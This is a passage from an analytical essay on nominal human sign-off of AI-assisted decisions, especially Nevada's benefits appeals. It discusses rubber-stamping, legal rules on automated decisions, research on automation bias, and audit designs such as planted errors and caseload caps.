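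None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment adopted in June postponed them from August 2026. In July The National Law Review gave the new dates as 2 December 2027, for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also affects a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is making or helping to make decisions about them. The negotiators set a fixed starting date for that duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

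### Laws that ask for a human decision

Some rules require only that a human make the final decision. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels by their impact. A system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.

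The directive doesn't define what counts as making the final decision. An official who signs whatever the software recommends makes the final decision if that means exercising formal authority, but not if it means working out the answer. A department under pressure has a reason to prefer the first reading.

California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty. It stops an employer from linking dismissals directly to a productivity score, but it protects a warehouse worker much less if a manager can satisfy it by clicking "confirm" on a list of names. Whether that click is enough will depend on how courts interpret "alone". They could reasonably ask, as the Amsterdam court did, whether the human's part was purely symbolic.

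UNESCO published guidelines for courts in December 2025 that treat AI as an aid to judges and leave decisions to humans. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, went further in a 2025 report to the General Assembly, arguing that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal includes access to a human judge.

Satterthwaite's argument rests on a right that people already have, so a government can't dismiss it as a preference about technology. It also gives a reason to care what the judge does, because a judge who adopts a company's output without assessing it isn't deciding independently of the company, even if nobody has put pressure on her. A defendant with a human on the bench may therefore have access to a judge in the sense of UNESCO's guidelines but not to an independent judge in Satterthwaite's sense.

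### What a token human is worth

Under Article 22, an organisation can gain a lot by having a human appear to decide. Suppose a car insurer in the EU handles 1,000 claims a month with software. Reviewing every claim properly, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours, while clicking through them at ten seconds each would take less than three. If the insurer openly automated the decisions under one of the exceptions, and a tenth of the customers asked for a human to intervene, their requests would take 50 hours at half an hour each.

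| How the insurer decides | Staff time per month | What a refused customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Real review of every claim | 500 hours | A human assessment, but no further rights under Article 22 |
| Open automation | 50 hours | A human assessment if he asks, and the right to contest the refusal |
| A click on every claim, which nobody detects | Under 3 hours | Neither |

Having an employee click to approve the machine's decision is the cheapest option for the insurer and the worst for the customer. If the insurer admitted that a machine had decided his claim, he could demand that a person look at it. The click is also unlawful, because the decision is still solely automated when human involvement is only symbolic. But the customer sees only a letter with a name on it, so he is unlikely to ask for rights he has no reason to think he has.

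The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's impact, reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. Many others call their systems "decision support". The ICO infers that true automation is rare because people remain involved, but its recruitment report found that employers often used the "decision support" label for tools with no meaningful human involvement. The 1% may therefore reflect how organisations describe their systems more than how they make decisions.

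Among UK organisations that use AI, 67% report significant checking of its output and only 2% report no oversight. These figures are self-reported. An employer that claims to have a human in charge won't provide the safeguards for automated decisions, whether the claim is cynical or the employer has never watched its recruiters at work.

The British reform gives employers less reason to pretend that a human made the decision. An employer that admits its software rejects applicants no longer has to find an exception to a ban, and only has to provide the safeguards. AK Europa would see the loss of the ban as a drawback, and it is one, because the ban also gave employers a reason to pay for real review. But a rejected applicant may gain more from being told that software turned him down, and having the right to ask a person to look again, than from a ban that the employer avoids by having someone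 click "approve".

The incentive to use nominal human sign-off remains strongest where British limits on automated decisions are strict. An organisation can automate a decision that uses health data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is made for a contract or under a law and also meets a public interest condition. An insurer that can't meet these conditions has to involve a human, so people claiming for a disability are the most likely to get a nominal sign-off.

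The Dutch fine of €825 million for decisions made without human involvement could push companies the same way. A company may respond by hiring people to review decisions properly, or by hiring one person to approve them all. It would take another investigation, with access to the company's records, to tell which it had done.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by basing rights on whether a tool influenced a decision, rather than on whether a human was absent from it. Canada's directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department must still assess a tool's impact, give notice of it and explain the decision when an official signs off. Australia will do something similar from 10 December 2026, when organisations must disclose certain automated systems in their privacy policies. Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can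 Prepare* (2026) explains that this can include a program that is a key factor in a human's decision. Disclosure in a privacy policy gives little protection to someone who has just lost his job, but his employer can't avoid the duty to disclose by having a manager approve the program's recommendation.

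## What can be said for signing without review?

Some arguments for signing without review are good, and the offices that do it aren't always lazy or cynical. An insurance employee who approves every claim with a click does nothing for customers, but a colleague who reads the claims badly may leave them worse off.

### Too many decisions

Samaha acknowledges that rubber-stamping looks like a way to dodge responsibility. But Walters explains in his Jotwell review that it can also be a predictable result of overload, when officials have the authority to decide far more than they have time for. It can even be a rational way to handle less important decisions.

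Signing some drafts without review might give referees enough time to review the others well. Suppose Nevada's referees have 100 hours for 1,000 drafts. If they divide the time equally, each draft gets six minutes, which is too little to check a disputed one. But if 850 of the appeals depend on a date or a sum, the referees could sign those unread and spend 40 minutes on each of the other 150.

The weak point is the sorting, because somebody has to find out which appeals are simple. If the tool does this, the facts it overlooks will affect who gets the 40 minutes. The man who filed late because his father was dying would probably be among the 850, since his draft mentions only the missed deadline.

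Samaha compares ways of deciding by the resources they use and the quality of the decisions, and rubber-stamping often does badly on both. Independent judgment and open delegation each need only one person, but rubber-stamping needs two. If the second person doesn't review the case, she uses resources without improving the decision, and if she reviews it a little, she uses more.

Even for the 850 simple appeals, then, it would be cheaper to let the computer's ruling take effect without a signature. Signing the rulings unread makes sense mainly when the law requires a signature and the office can neither change the law nor hire more referees. Samaha's abstract in Notice & Comment describes some rubber-stamping as a second-best adaptation to legal constraints and heavy workloads. That may excuse the office, but it's also a reason for legislators to change the law or pay for more referees.

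Samaha also thinks people who complain about the secrecy of rubber-stamping often just dislike the result. He is probably right, since a claimant who wins rarely asks whether the referee read his file. But a losing claimant may have a good complaint even if he would not have made it had he won.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers can also do harm. Suppose again that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and that each case has only two possible outcomes. A weak reviewer overrides 60 recommendations, of which 10 were wrong and 50 were right. She corrects 10 errors and adds 50, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 90.

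She finds errors more than three times as well as random choice, which would have caught only three on average. But when 95% of recommendations are right, most of the ones she doubts will be right too. Her overrides reduce errors only if more than half of those overrides are justified.

Whether she does harm also depends on the tool. Here is what happens if she always catches a fifth of the wrong recommendations and spoils one in 19 of the correct ones, as she did above:

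| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught | Correct ones spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 100 | 20 | 47 | 127 |
| 300 | 60 | 37 | 277 |

This reviewer starts to help only once the tool is wrong in about 21% of cases. Google's contract would allow 10% of Nevada's drafts to be wrong. At that rate, claimants would get fewer wrong rulings if she signed every draft without reading it.

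Research on people who work with AI supports the same conclusion. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI wasn't. This is compatible with the experiment in which RisCanvi improved people's predictions, because that experiment compared people with the tool to people without it, not to the tool alone.

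In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) makes a broader case against insisting on human decision-makers. He argues that where a person and a machine-learning tool could both do a task, the tool will often make fewer errors overall. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at identifying defective water pipes, and the people who took over had a far lower hit rate.

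Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by an accurate tool that also respects due process, privacy and equality. He takes seriously the possibility that a tool's errors may fall mostly on one racial group, but he doubts that returning to human decision-makers would solve the problem. People could distribute their errors just as unfairly and make more of them.

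Huq also doubts that people's dignity entitles them to a human decision-maker. In a mass system such as welfare, an official may judge someone in minutes, air his flaws and take a dislike to him, and that person might prefer a machine. Huq points out that nobody is entitled to mercy either. That is true of a pardon, but if the rules let a referee excuse a late appeal for good reason, the man who was at his father's bedside is asking the referee to apply the rule, not to show mercy.

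The accuracy argument is strong, but it treats all errors as equal. Suppose the weak reviewer's 10 good overrides gave benefits to people the tool had wrongly refused, and her 50 bad ones gave benefits to people who weren't entitled to them. Anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than five times as bad as a wrongful payment should want her to keep reviewing. American criminal law also treats some errors as worse than others. In a 1970 case that Huq cites, Justice Harlan thought it far worse to convict an innocent man than to free a guilty one.

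A tool's accuracy may also be measured on a different question from the one that has to be decided. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. The legal question may be whether a man had good cause to resign, while the tool, however accurate, in effect checks whether his papers resemble those of people who won. But Solove and Matsumi also think that people often review algorithms' output badly, so their article doesn't support keeping a weak reviewer.

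Somebody also has to find out how many recommendations are wrong. An office where everyone signs without reading won't know whether the figure is 50 in 1,000 or 300, and the weak reviewer does harm if it is below about 210 but helps if it is above. The case for not reviewing most drafts therefore depends on someone carefully reviewing a few of them.

Even if the tool is excellent, its accuracy doesn't justify having a referee sign the rulings. A referee who signs all 1,000 drafts unread lets through the same 50 errors as a computer that posted the rulings itself. If accuracy is all that matters, the office should do without the referee or give her the difficult appeals.

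### Do people accept it?

A signature might still be useful because people want one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and that many take "having your day in court" to mean that another human will hear them. If they find robot judges unfair, they may be less willing to obey it.

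In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tried to measure by experiment how much human involvement people need. They used short descriptions of predictive policing, school admissions and refugee matching. In some versions a person had full discretion, and in others a machine decided alone. In two further versions a person worked with a machine's predictions and was either highly or barely involved.

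Hermstrüwer and Langenbach then studied courts with three other researchers. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and kept the final say. Participants also learned whether the human's review was thorough or brief, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

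People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human judge. Adding a human with the final say closed this gap, even when the human barely looked at the case. It closed completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. According to the seminar announcement, Black participants also saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts to begin with. They may have had less faith in human judges and so been less reassured by a human signature, but the experiments don't establish this.

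These results are encouraging for an office that signs recommendations without reading them. The usual objection is that people accept such decisions because they wrongly believe somebody considered their case. That fairly describes a claimant who sees only a name at the bottom of a letter, but it fits the experiments less well, since some participants knew the review was brief and still found the procedure fair.

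Perhaps the participants assumed that an experienced judge can spot an injustice at a glance. A harder test would be to tell them that the judge spends ten seconds on each case and changes one recommendation in 170, as the Polish counsellors did. If they still thought this fair, the office would have a real argument and could print the figures on its letters, though it's hard to imagine an office doing that. The participants were also judging procedures they had only read about, and people may be more demanding when their own rent depends on the result.

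Chen and colleagues themselves warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. Wilson and colleagues use the same word for language that shows a system in the best possible light without disclosing its uncomfortable side, much as greenwashing makes products look better for the environment than they are.

Wilson and colleagues mainly object to the phrase "human in the loop". It suits a remote-controlled robot, whose sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. But a decision about someone's benefits has no such loop, and readers can't tell from the phrase what the human did. They suggest asking what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. If the human has no evident effect, they think the phrase is probably humanwashing. Their article analyses language and doesn't measure how many people the phrase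 misleads.

By this test, a letter can mislead a claimant even if every word in it is true. The referee did sign the ruling, and she has the authority to change it. But the claimant takes comfort from believing that she reviewed his case, which doesn't protect him if she didn't. That comfort may even hurt him by discouraging him from appealing. If 50 rulings are wrong and the signature persuades half of those claimants not to appeal, 25 people give up cases they could have won.

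Acceptance doesn't show that anyone had the right to decide, either. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out that Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because these look objective, their owners often keep them secret, and people stop questioning institutions they deal with every day. They still give acceptance some weight, since public disapproval can push organisations to behave better. But that only works if the public knows what the organisations are doing wrong.

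An office may also be able to win acceptance without a misleading signature. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) found in experiments with 4,250 participants that people considered decisions fairer when they came with reasons, whether a human or a machine had decided. Sufficiently individual reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness. This method can mislead people too, because a generated reason may not be the one that produced the decision, but at least they know a machine decided.

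The preference for human decisions may fade. Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem sensible and mundane to our children, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may one day demand that AI make government decisions. If the preference does fade, an office that keeps nominal signatures only to please people will eventually be collecting signatures that nobody wants.

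### Rules, appeals and audits

A defender of nominal sign-off need not claim that the signature improves accuracy or trust. On this view, a ruling is legitimate because elected legislators wrote the rules, the agency tested the tool and published the results, independent auditors audit the tool every year, and anyone who loses can appeal. The signature only marks when the ruling takes effect.

Much of modern government already works this way. Legislators hand decisions to expert agencies, and judges often can't tell whether the experts are right, but they can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) applies these lessons to letting AI systems make AI governance decisions. It recommends delegating only for specific, limited purposes, ruling out some areas entirely, and requiring the systems to give reasons,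 follow established procedures and consider public input.

Nevada's tool would meet some of these conditions, since it has one limited purpose and its drafts contain reasons. But the public had no part in making the rules the tool follows, and Senator Neal complained that departments adopted AI without legislation. An agency that wants to rely on publicly approved rules needs public approval of the rules its software actually applies.

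Stone and Mittelstadt accept that much power is already legitimate. A company that may lawfully hire and fire doesn't need fresh permission each time. But the old approval may not be enough, because automation can bring in outside experts who make substantive policy choices without ever having been given the power to do so. When judges began to use COMPAS, its private developer gained influence over who went to jail, and Stone and Mittelstadt think this new relationship needed its own justification.

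Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that some decisions require a human to take part in the deciding and answer for the decision. No amount of surrounding procedure can replace this, and checking the results afterwards isn't sufficient. They call these decisions the non-delegable core, an idea Engin developed with David Hand. It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgments that depend on context and that nobody can fully specify in advance.

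They argue that somebody must bear responsibility for such a decision, and a machine can't. They leave open whether humans decide better. They accept that well-designed software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge, but say that this only improves what the system does and doesn't provide anyone to answer for it. Having a second AI check the first wouldn't help either, since there would still be no responsible human.

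The defender can reply that humans wrote the rules, so the decisions are already human. Engin and colleagues answer that rules can't settle these cases beforehand. Nevada's legislators may have written that a claimant can resign for good cause, but they didn't decide whether an employer halving someone's hours counts as good cause. If software settles that question, the legislators didn't make the decision.

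This is convincing for "good cause", but it doesn't fit everything in the core. A fine for running a red light is an exercise of coercive power, yet the law can specify almost everything about it in advance. Only the last of the four criteria is about judgments that rules can't settle, so the answer to the defender works for decisions that meet it and is much weaker for the others. For an irreversible decision under a precise rule, the argument would have to rest on the harm an uncorrected mistake would do.

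Huq draws a similar line, although he rejects a general right to a human decision. His introduction says that machines shouldn't decide when the decision involves ethical or other morally charged judgments, or when there is nothing suitable to predict. But he thinks machines could feasibly handle welfare decisions and the predictions judges use in bail and sentencing, whereas Engin and colleagues count individual welfare and bail decisions as typical of the core.

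They may partly be talking about different questions. A tool may well predict better than a judge whether a defendant will return for trial. But how great a risk justifies locking up someone who hasn't been convicted is a moral judgment. A legislature could make that judgment in advance by setting a threshold, which a machine could then apply. If the law instead tells the judge to weigh the risk against the defendant's job and children, nobody has made the judgment until she does.

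Engin and colleagues recognize that their requirement gets harder to meet as the tools improve, because people can second-guess a better system less usefully and are more tempted to defer to it. A reviewer who overrides a nearly perfect tool will usually be wrong, so people who want a human in the core may have to accept some additional errors there. Engin and colleagues also say that a state fails the public if it refuses a system that would materially improve results, so they would want the judge to use the prediction and then decide what to do about it.

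### Admitting that nobody looked

Many of these defences work better for openly declared automation than for nominal sign-off. Open automation saves more time, lets just as many errors through, and doesn't depend on people falsely believing that someone reviewed the decision. A refused claimant knows to ask for a person, and the agency has to answer for the tool because it can't point to someone who signed off.

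One argument for keeping a nominal signatory is that she may sometimes intervene. About half of the Polish counsellors overrode the program at least once, and a referee who glances at a draft might notice that the person accused of fraud is dead. But an office can give staff the power to stop an absurd ruling without telling every claimant that a person approved the decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, staff would then serve as a switch instead of a gate.

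Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that replacing people with automation does not guarantee accountability. Engin and colleagues recount that officials gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, to establish who was accountable. An openly automated system needs someone responsible for it from the start, and auditors who check whether its rules are lawful as well as whether its sums are right.

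Signing without review also needs an appeal process that people use. Suppose the 50 wrong decisions in 1,000 are all refusals, ten of the 50 people appeal, and nine of them win. The other 41 never get their money. A careful reviewer could have done better, like the one in the earlier example who read the files and left 30 wrong decisions. People who are ill, can't read the letter, or have given up on officials are probably the least likely to appeal.

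Appeals can even add errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low but correct grades and persuade fallible humans to raise them. He wants reviewers to look mainly at how the tool performs overall. That would catch a fault that affects many people, but it may not help someone with an unusual problem. Huq recounts the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. The error came to light only when one person looked into her result.

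How much this matters depends on the decision. Pasquale's exception for simple, low-stakes cases, such as red-light tickets, seems sound, since the rule is precise and a refund corrects a mistake. In these cases, openly automating the decision and offering a quick appeal to a person is more legitimate than having an officer sign tickets unread, and it frees the officer for more useful work.

Low-stakes decisions can add up, though. A program that wrongly takes €10 from each of 100,000 people has taken a million euros, and hardly any of them will appeal over €10. Engin and colleagues make a related point about social media moderation, where no single decision matters much but millions of them can narrow what the public gets to discuss. They want an institution with the power to monitor and correct the overall pattern. For small decisions, such audits probably protect people better than a signature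 would.

First decisions on benefits are harder. An agency could reasonably let a computer work out the weekly payment if it tells the claimant so and keeps paying during any appeal. Refusing a claim because the claimant had no good reason to resign involves judgment, and he may lose his home before anyone hears his case. An agency that automates such refusals should at least make the appeal automatic, so that a person considers the case even if the claimant doesn't ask.

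Declaring that a decision was automated isn't enough when the decision is a prison sentence, the removal of a child or a finding that someone lied. It would be more honest than an unread signature, and the person affected would know what to challenge. But they would still lose their freedom, their child or their reputation even though nobody with the right to decide had considered whether they should.

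Where declared automation is acceptable, it is largely because a person finally considers the case on appeal. Nevada has put its drafting tool into the appeal itself, where the referee may be both the first and the last person to consider the facts properly. An agency that has to save time by signing drafts unread should do it at almost any other stage.

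## How can an institution make a sign-off real and check that it is?

If referees sign AI drafts in appeals, DETR has to make sure that they also judge the appeals. Samaha's article compares ways to reduce rubber-stamping, and according to its abstract in Notice & Comment, the ones that work best tend to cost the most. These include live explanations and "thoughtfulness audits", which presumably check whether officials thought about what they approved. Cheaper measures, such as personal signatures and waiting periods, have limited effects. For example, a referee could still sign a draft unread after a three-day wait. Samaha adds that cheap machine-written reasons make rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop.

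### Deciding before seeing the draft

A referee who has just finished a hearing could record who should win, and why, before the software shows her its draft. People who see a recommendation first tend to judge the case from that starting point, which psychologists call anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested techniques that make people think before they accept an AI system's answer. Participants who used these techniques overrelied on the AI significantly less often than those who only received explanations of its advice.

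These techniques most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) also notes that participants gave the lowest ratings to the techniques that worked best, so an office that lets its referees choose the screen they like may end up with the least useful one. It adds that the experiment left open whether such techniques work when people rely on AI-generated text, as referees do in Nevada.

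Laboratory results may not carry over to professionals either. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used people hired online, who had no stake or expertise in the task. Studies that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI, since online workers try to finish as many tasks as possible. Nevada's referees are experts doing their own job, which is reassuring, but a referee with forty drafts waiting also has a reason to hurry.

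Recording a first judgment helps the referee give reasons, because she has her own view to compare with the draft. It also supports her standing to decide, because the person who holds the office has judged the appeal. A referee who refuses most claims could still type "refuse" every time without thinking, so the office should also ask her which fact decided the case.

The office could learn more from the records than from an override rate. Suppose referees initially disagree with 150 of 1,000 drafts but change only 20. The 2% override rate might suggest that they nearly always agreed with the tool, but the records would show that they gave up their own view 130 times. Some of those changes of mind will be right, since a draft may cite a law the referee had forgotten. An auditor could read the 130 cases to find out which.

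### Reasons for agreeing

Polish counsellors had to justify changing a profile but not accepting one. An experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. Its 2,784 participants did an annotation task with an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort.

An office can remove the difference by asking for reasons in both cases. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of AI-assisted decisions in the UK, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping. They add that researchers still need to study which kinds of documentation improve decisions.

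Written reasons for agreeing serve reason-giving and accountability, because a later investigator can see what the referee relied on. But a referee who can have a model write the ruling can also have it write her reasons. An open comment box would soon fill with plausible paragraphs that nobody had thought about. It would be harder to fake a short answer to a specific question, such as what the claimant's best argument was and where in the hearing he made it. A good enough model could answer that too, so the office can't rely on written answers alone.

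### Time to read the file

A referee can't read a 12,000-word file during a five-minute sign-off. That is about as many words as people speak in an 80-minute hearing. At 240 words a minute, reading the file once takes 50 minutes, so in five minutes she can read at most a tenth of it.

She can still do something useful in five minutes if she held the hearing herself. She could spend one minute writing down her own conclusion, two reading a 500-word draft, and two looking up the document that matters most, such as a payslip. If she heard the case that morning, this may be a real review, because she already knows the testimony. But she wouldn't have time to check the tool's summary against the transcript, or to find a document that the draft leaves out and nobody mentioned at the hearing. An officer who has never met the claimant could do little more than proofread in the same five minutes.

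The same arithmetic shows where a cap on caseload would have to be. If a referee spends 50 minutes reading and ten minutes deciding, she can handle seven appeals in a seven-hour day. At five minutes each, she could sign 84. Here is how many referees it would take to clear a backlog of 40,000 appeals, as large as Nevada's during the pandemic, in one year if each of them works 1,600 hours:

| Time per appeal after the hearing | Referees needed |
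|---|---|
| Three hours, without the tool | 75 |
| One hour, reading the whole file | 25 |
| Five minutes | About 2 |

DETR could therefore have its referees read every file and still save two thirds of the time, if the drafts need little rewriting. Much of the saving beyond that would come from referees not reading the files.

A caseload cap serves all four grounds, since each of them takes time. But a referee can still rush through her files without reading them. Pasquale worries that Nevada's referees might rubber-stamp plausible drafts to raise their measured productivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also warns against targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If DETR capped the caseload but promoted whoever signed fastest, its referees would still have a reason to rush.

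In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Under this time pressure, participants often tried to check every grade, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for mistakes they expected from the AI or concentrating on borderline grades. Only four small groups took part, and the study provides more evidence about how they experienced the work than about how many errors they caught.

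Time also helps only if the referee can open the whole file. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers can get the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If the software linked each finding in a draft to a page of the transcript, a referee could check them quickly, but she would also need a list of the documents and testimony that the draft omits. She may need the recording too, since software can transcribe a hearing wrongly.

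Access to the full record helps the reviewer give reasons, because she can answer an objection from the evidence instead of from the draft. It also helps her empathize, because the record may be the only place she can learn that the man who filed late was with his dying father.

### Doubtful cases and reviewers who disagree

An office that doesn't have an hour for every case might direct its referees' attention to the cases where the tool's prediction is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. With selective abstention, the system hides predictions that are too uncertain, and the person decides those cases alone. With selective friction, the person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones.

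They measure uncertainty by entropy. If a system gives one of two outcomes the probability *p*, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the system is certain and 1 when it considers both outcomes equally likely. It is about 0.88 at a probability of 30% or 70%, so an office that sets its threshold there will flag every prediction between those two probabilities.

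Sargeant and colleagues prefer flags to abstention for legal reasons, because flags put everybody through the same process and let the reviewer keep the prediction. But they didn't run an experiment and are unsure whether flags improve decisions. Groups that are rare in the training data will probably get more flags. A lender who sees a flag on a favourable prediction for someone from such a group might refuse the loan out of caution or prejudice. They cite research in which most of the lenders' overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already better off.

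People may also ignore warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing but required five written warnings with every report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and have already seen the score. A warning attached to every report also doesn't help a judge identify which scores to doubt.

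Flags would support reason-giving in Nevada if they led referees to think harder about some appeals. However, a model that drafts text doesn't automatically give a reliable probability that the claimant should win. It may also assign high confidence to its worst mistakes, such as overlooking the hospital stay. Referees who get used to the flags might sign the unflagged drafts even faster.

A flag won't help if the reviewer is afraid to disagree. Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (she mustn't be exhausted, for example), and the intention to do the job properly. An office that treats every override as a fault can undermine that intention, even if it provides the power and the knowledge.

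DETR investigates disagreements between referees and the tool, which helps it repair the tool but also means a referee can avoid an inquiry by agreeing. DETR could investigate just as many agreements, start each inquiry with the tool instead of the referee, and keep override counts out of performance reviews. It could also let a referee refuse to sign when she hasn't had time to check.

Such protection supports a referee's standing, because she can't use her power to judge if disagreeing may lose her a promotion. It also supports accountability, because she can fairly answer only for a ruling she was free to refuse. But the evidence on lenders shows that overrides can be biased, so the office still has to check them for patterns of bias.

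### Explaining the ruling to the claimant

Before a refusal takes effect, a referee could call the claimant, tell him the result and the main reason, and ask what she has missed. The man who filed late would tell her about the hospital, and she would have to answer him on the phone. The call therefore serves reason-giving and accountability. It also serves empathy, because she learns about his situation while she can still change the ruling. She would have good reason to read the file beforehand, since few people like admitting that they don't know a case.

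Calls take a lot of time. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 calls would take 250 hours. If the office called only the people it was about to refuse, and there were 400 of them, the calls would take 100 hours. Some people would rather write than talk, and a call doesn't help the claimant if the referee only reads out the draft.

In Nevada, the employer is often a party to the appeal, so a referee couldn't fairly take new arguments from the claimant alone. She could instead announce a provisional result at the end of the hearing, when both sides can respond. This takes a few minutes and puts her own judgment on the recording before the tool has drafted anything. It wouldn't suit appeals where she needs time to think or look up the law, but it might suit many ordinary ones.

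### Auditing the agreements

An office that wants to know whether these measures work has to examine cases where the referee agreed with the tool, because that is where the missed errors are. An experienced referee could decide a random sample of cases again from the full file, without seeing the draft. If one draft in ten is wrong, she would have to decide about 1,000 cases to find 100 wrong drafts, which would take 1,000 hours at an hour per case. A different decision would not always show an error, because two careful referees may disagree about a difficult appeal without either being wrong.

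Planting errors takes less work. The auditor takes a sound draft, changes something that should affect the result, such as the date on which the employer cut the claimant's hours, and sees whether the referee notices. Suppose the auditor plants 20 errors and the referees catch four, an error-catch rate of 20%. With so few errors, chance could easily make that figure wrong. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from about 6% to 44%, so the office still can't tell whether its referees miss nearly everything or catch almost half.

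| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the error-catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 6% to 44% |
| 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

About 100 planted errors are probably enough to judge an office. To test a new measure, the auditor could plant 80 errors before it is introduced and 80 afterwards. That would give the office roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of errors that referees catch. These figures treat each error as a separate test, so the uncertainty is larger if a few referees receive most of the errors.

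A hundred errors are far too few to judge individual referees. In an office with 20 referees, each would get five. Even if every referee catches half of the errors on average, there is almost an even chance that at least one will miss all five.

Planted errors also have to be rare, because referees who keep finding mistakes will start looking for them, and the audit will overstate how carefully they normally read. An auditor who changes one draft in 50 needs 5,000 drafts to plant 100 errors. The errors should also resemble the tool's own. Wrong dates are easy to plant, but DETR's tests found that the tool missed information in documents, so some planted errors should be omissions.

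Planting errors in live cases raises an ethical problem, because a claimant could lose his rent money to a test he never agreed to. The software would at least have to hold back every test ruling until the auditor had removed the error. But if the referee missed the error, she probably didn't review the case properly, so another referee should decide it. The claimant may then wait longer, but he'd be more certain to get a real review than claimants whose cases weren't audited.

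The office can avoid these risks by using copies of closed cases. This works well for officers who see only files, but not for Nevada's referees, who would notice that they had never held the hearing. For them, the office can either run a live audit with these precautions or have a sample of cases decided again, which is slower.

Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not where. If the detection rate is low across the whole office, managers should first change schedules and screens, since five-minute slots are a more likely cause than laziness among all 20 people. An audit mainly serves accountability, because a director who has seen the rate can't later claim he thought staff were really checking the recommendations they signed.

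### Building distrust into the institution

An agency that audits itself has an interest in a favorable result. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers are fallible. He draws on democratic theory, which holds that people can trust a government more safely when its institutions don't depend on trust. Democracies hold elections and keep courts independent because officials may abuse their power, and a jury has twelve members partly because one of them might be corrupt.

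Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who review it afterwards. A Nevada referee is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor is a second-degree one. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. A referee may be rushed or bored, for instance, and an outside auditor may want the agency to hire him again. Laux suggests six principles to deal with this, and each has a difficulty that he acknowledges:

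| Principle | What it could mean in Nevada | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | DETR shows by testing that referees catch the tool's errors | People may disagree about what a good outcome is |
| Periodical mandates | Outside auditors change every few years | New auditors have less experience |
| Collective decisions | Three referees decide the hardest appeals | Groups can amplify their members' errors |
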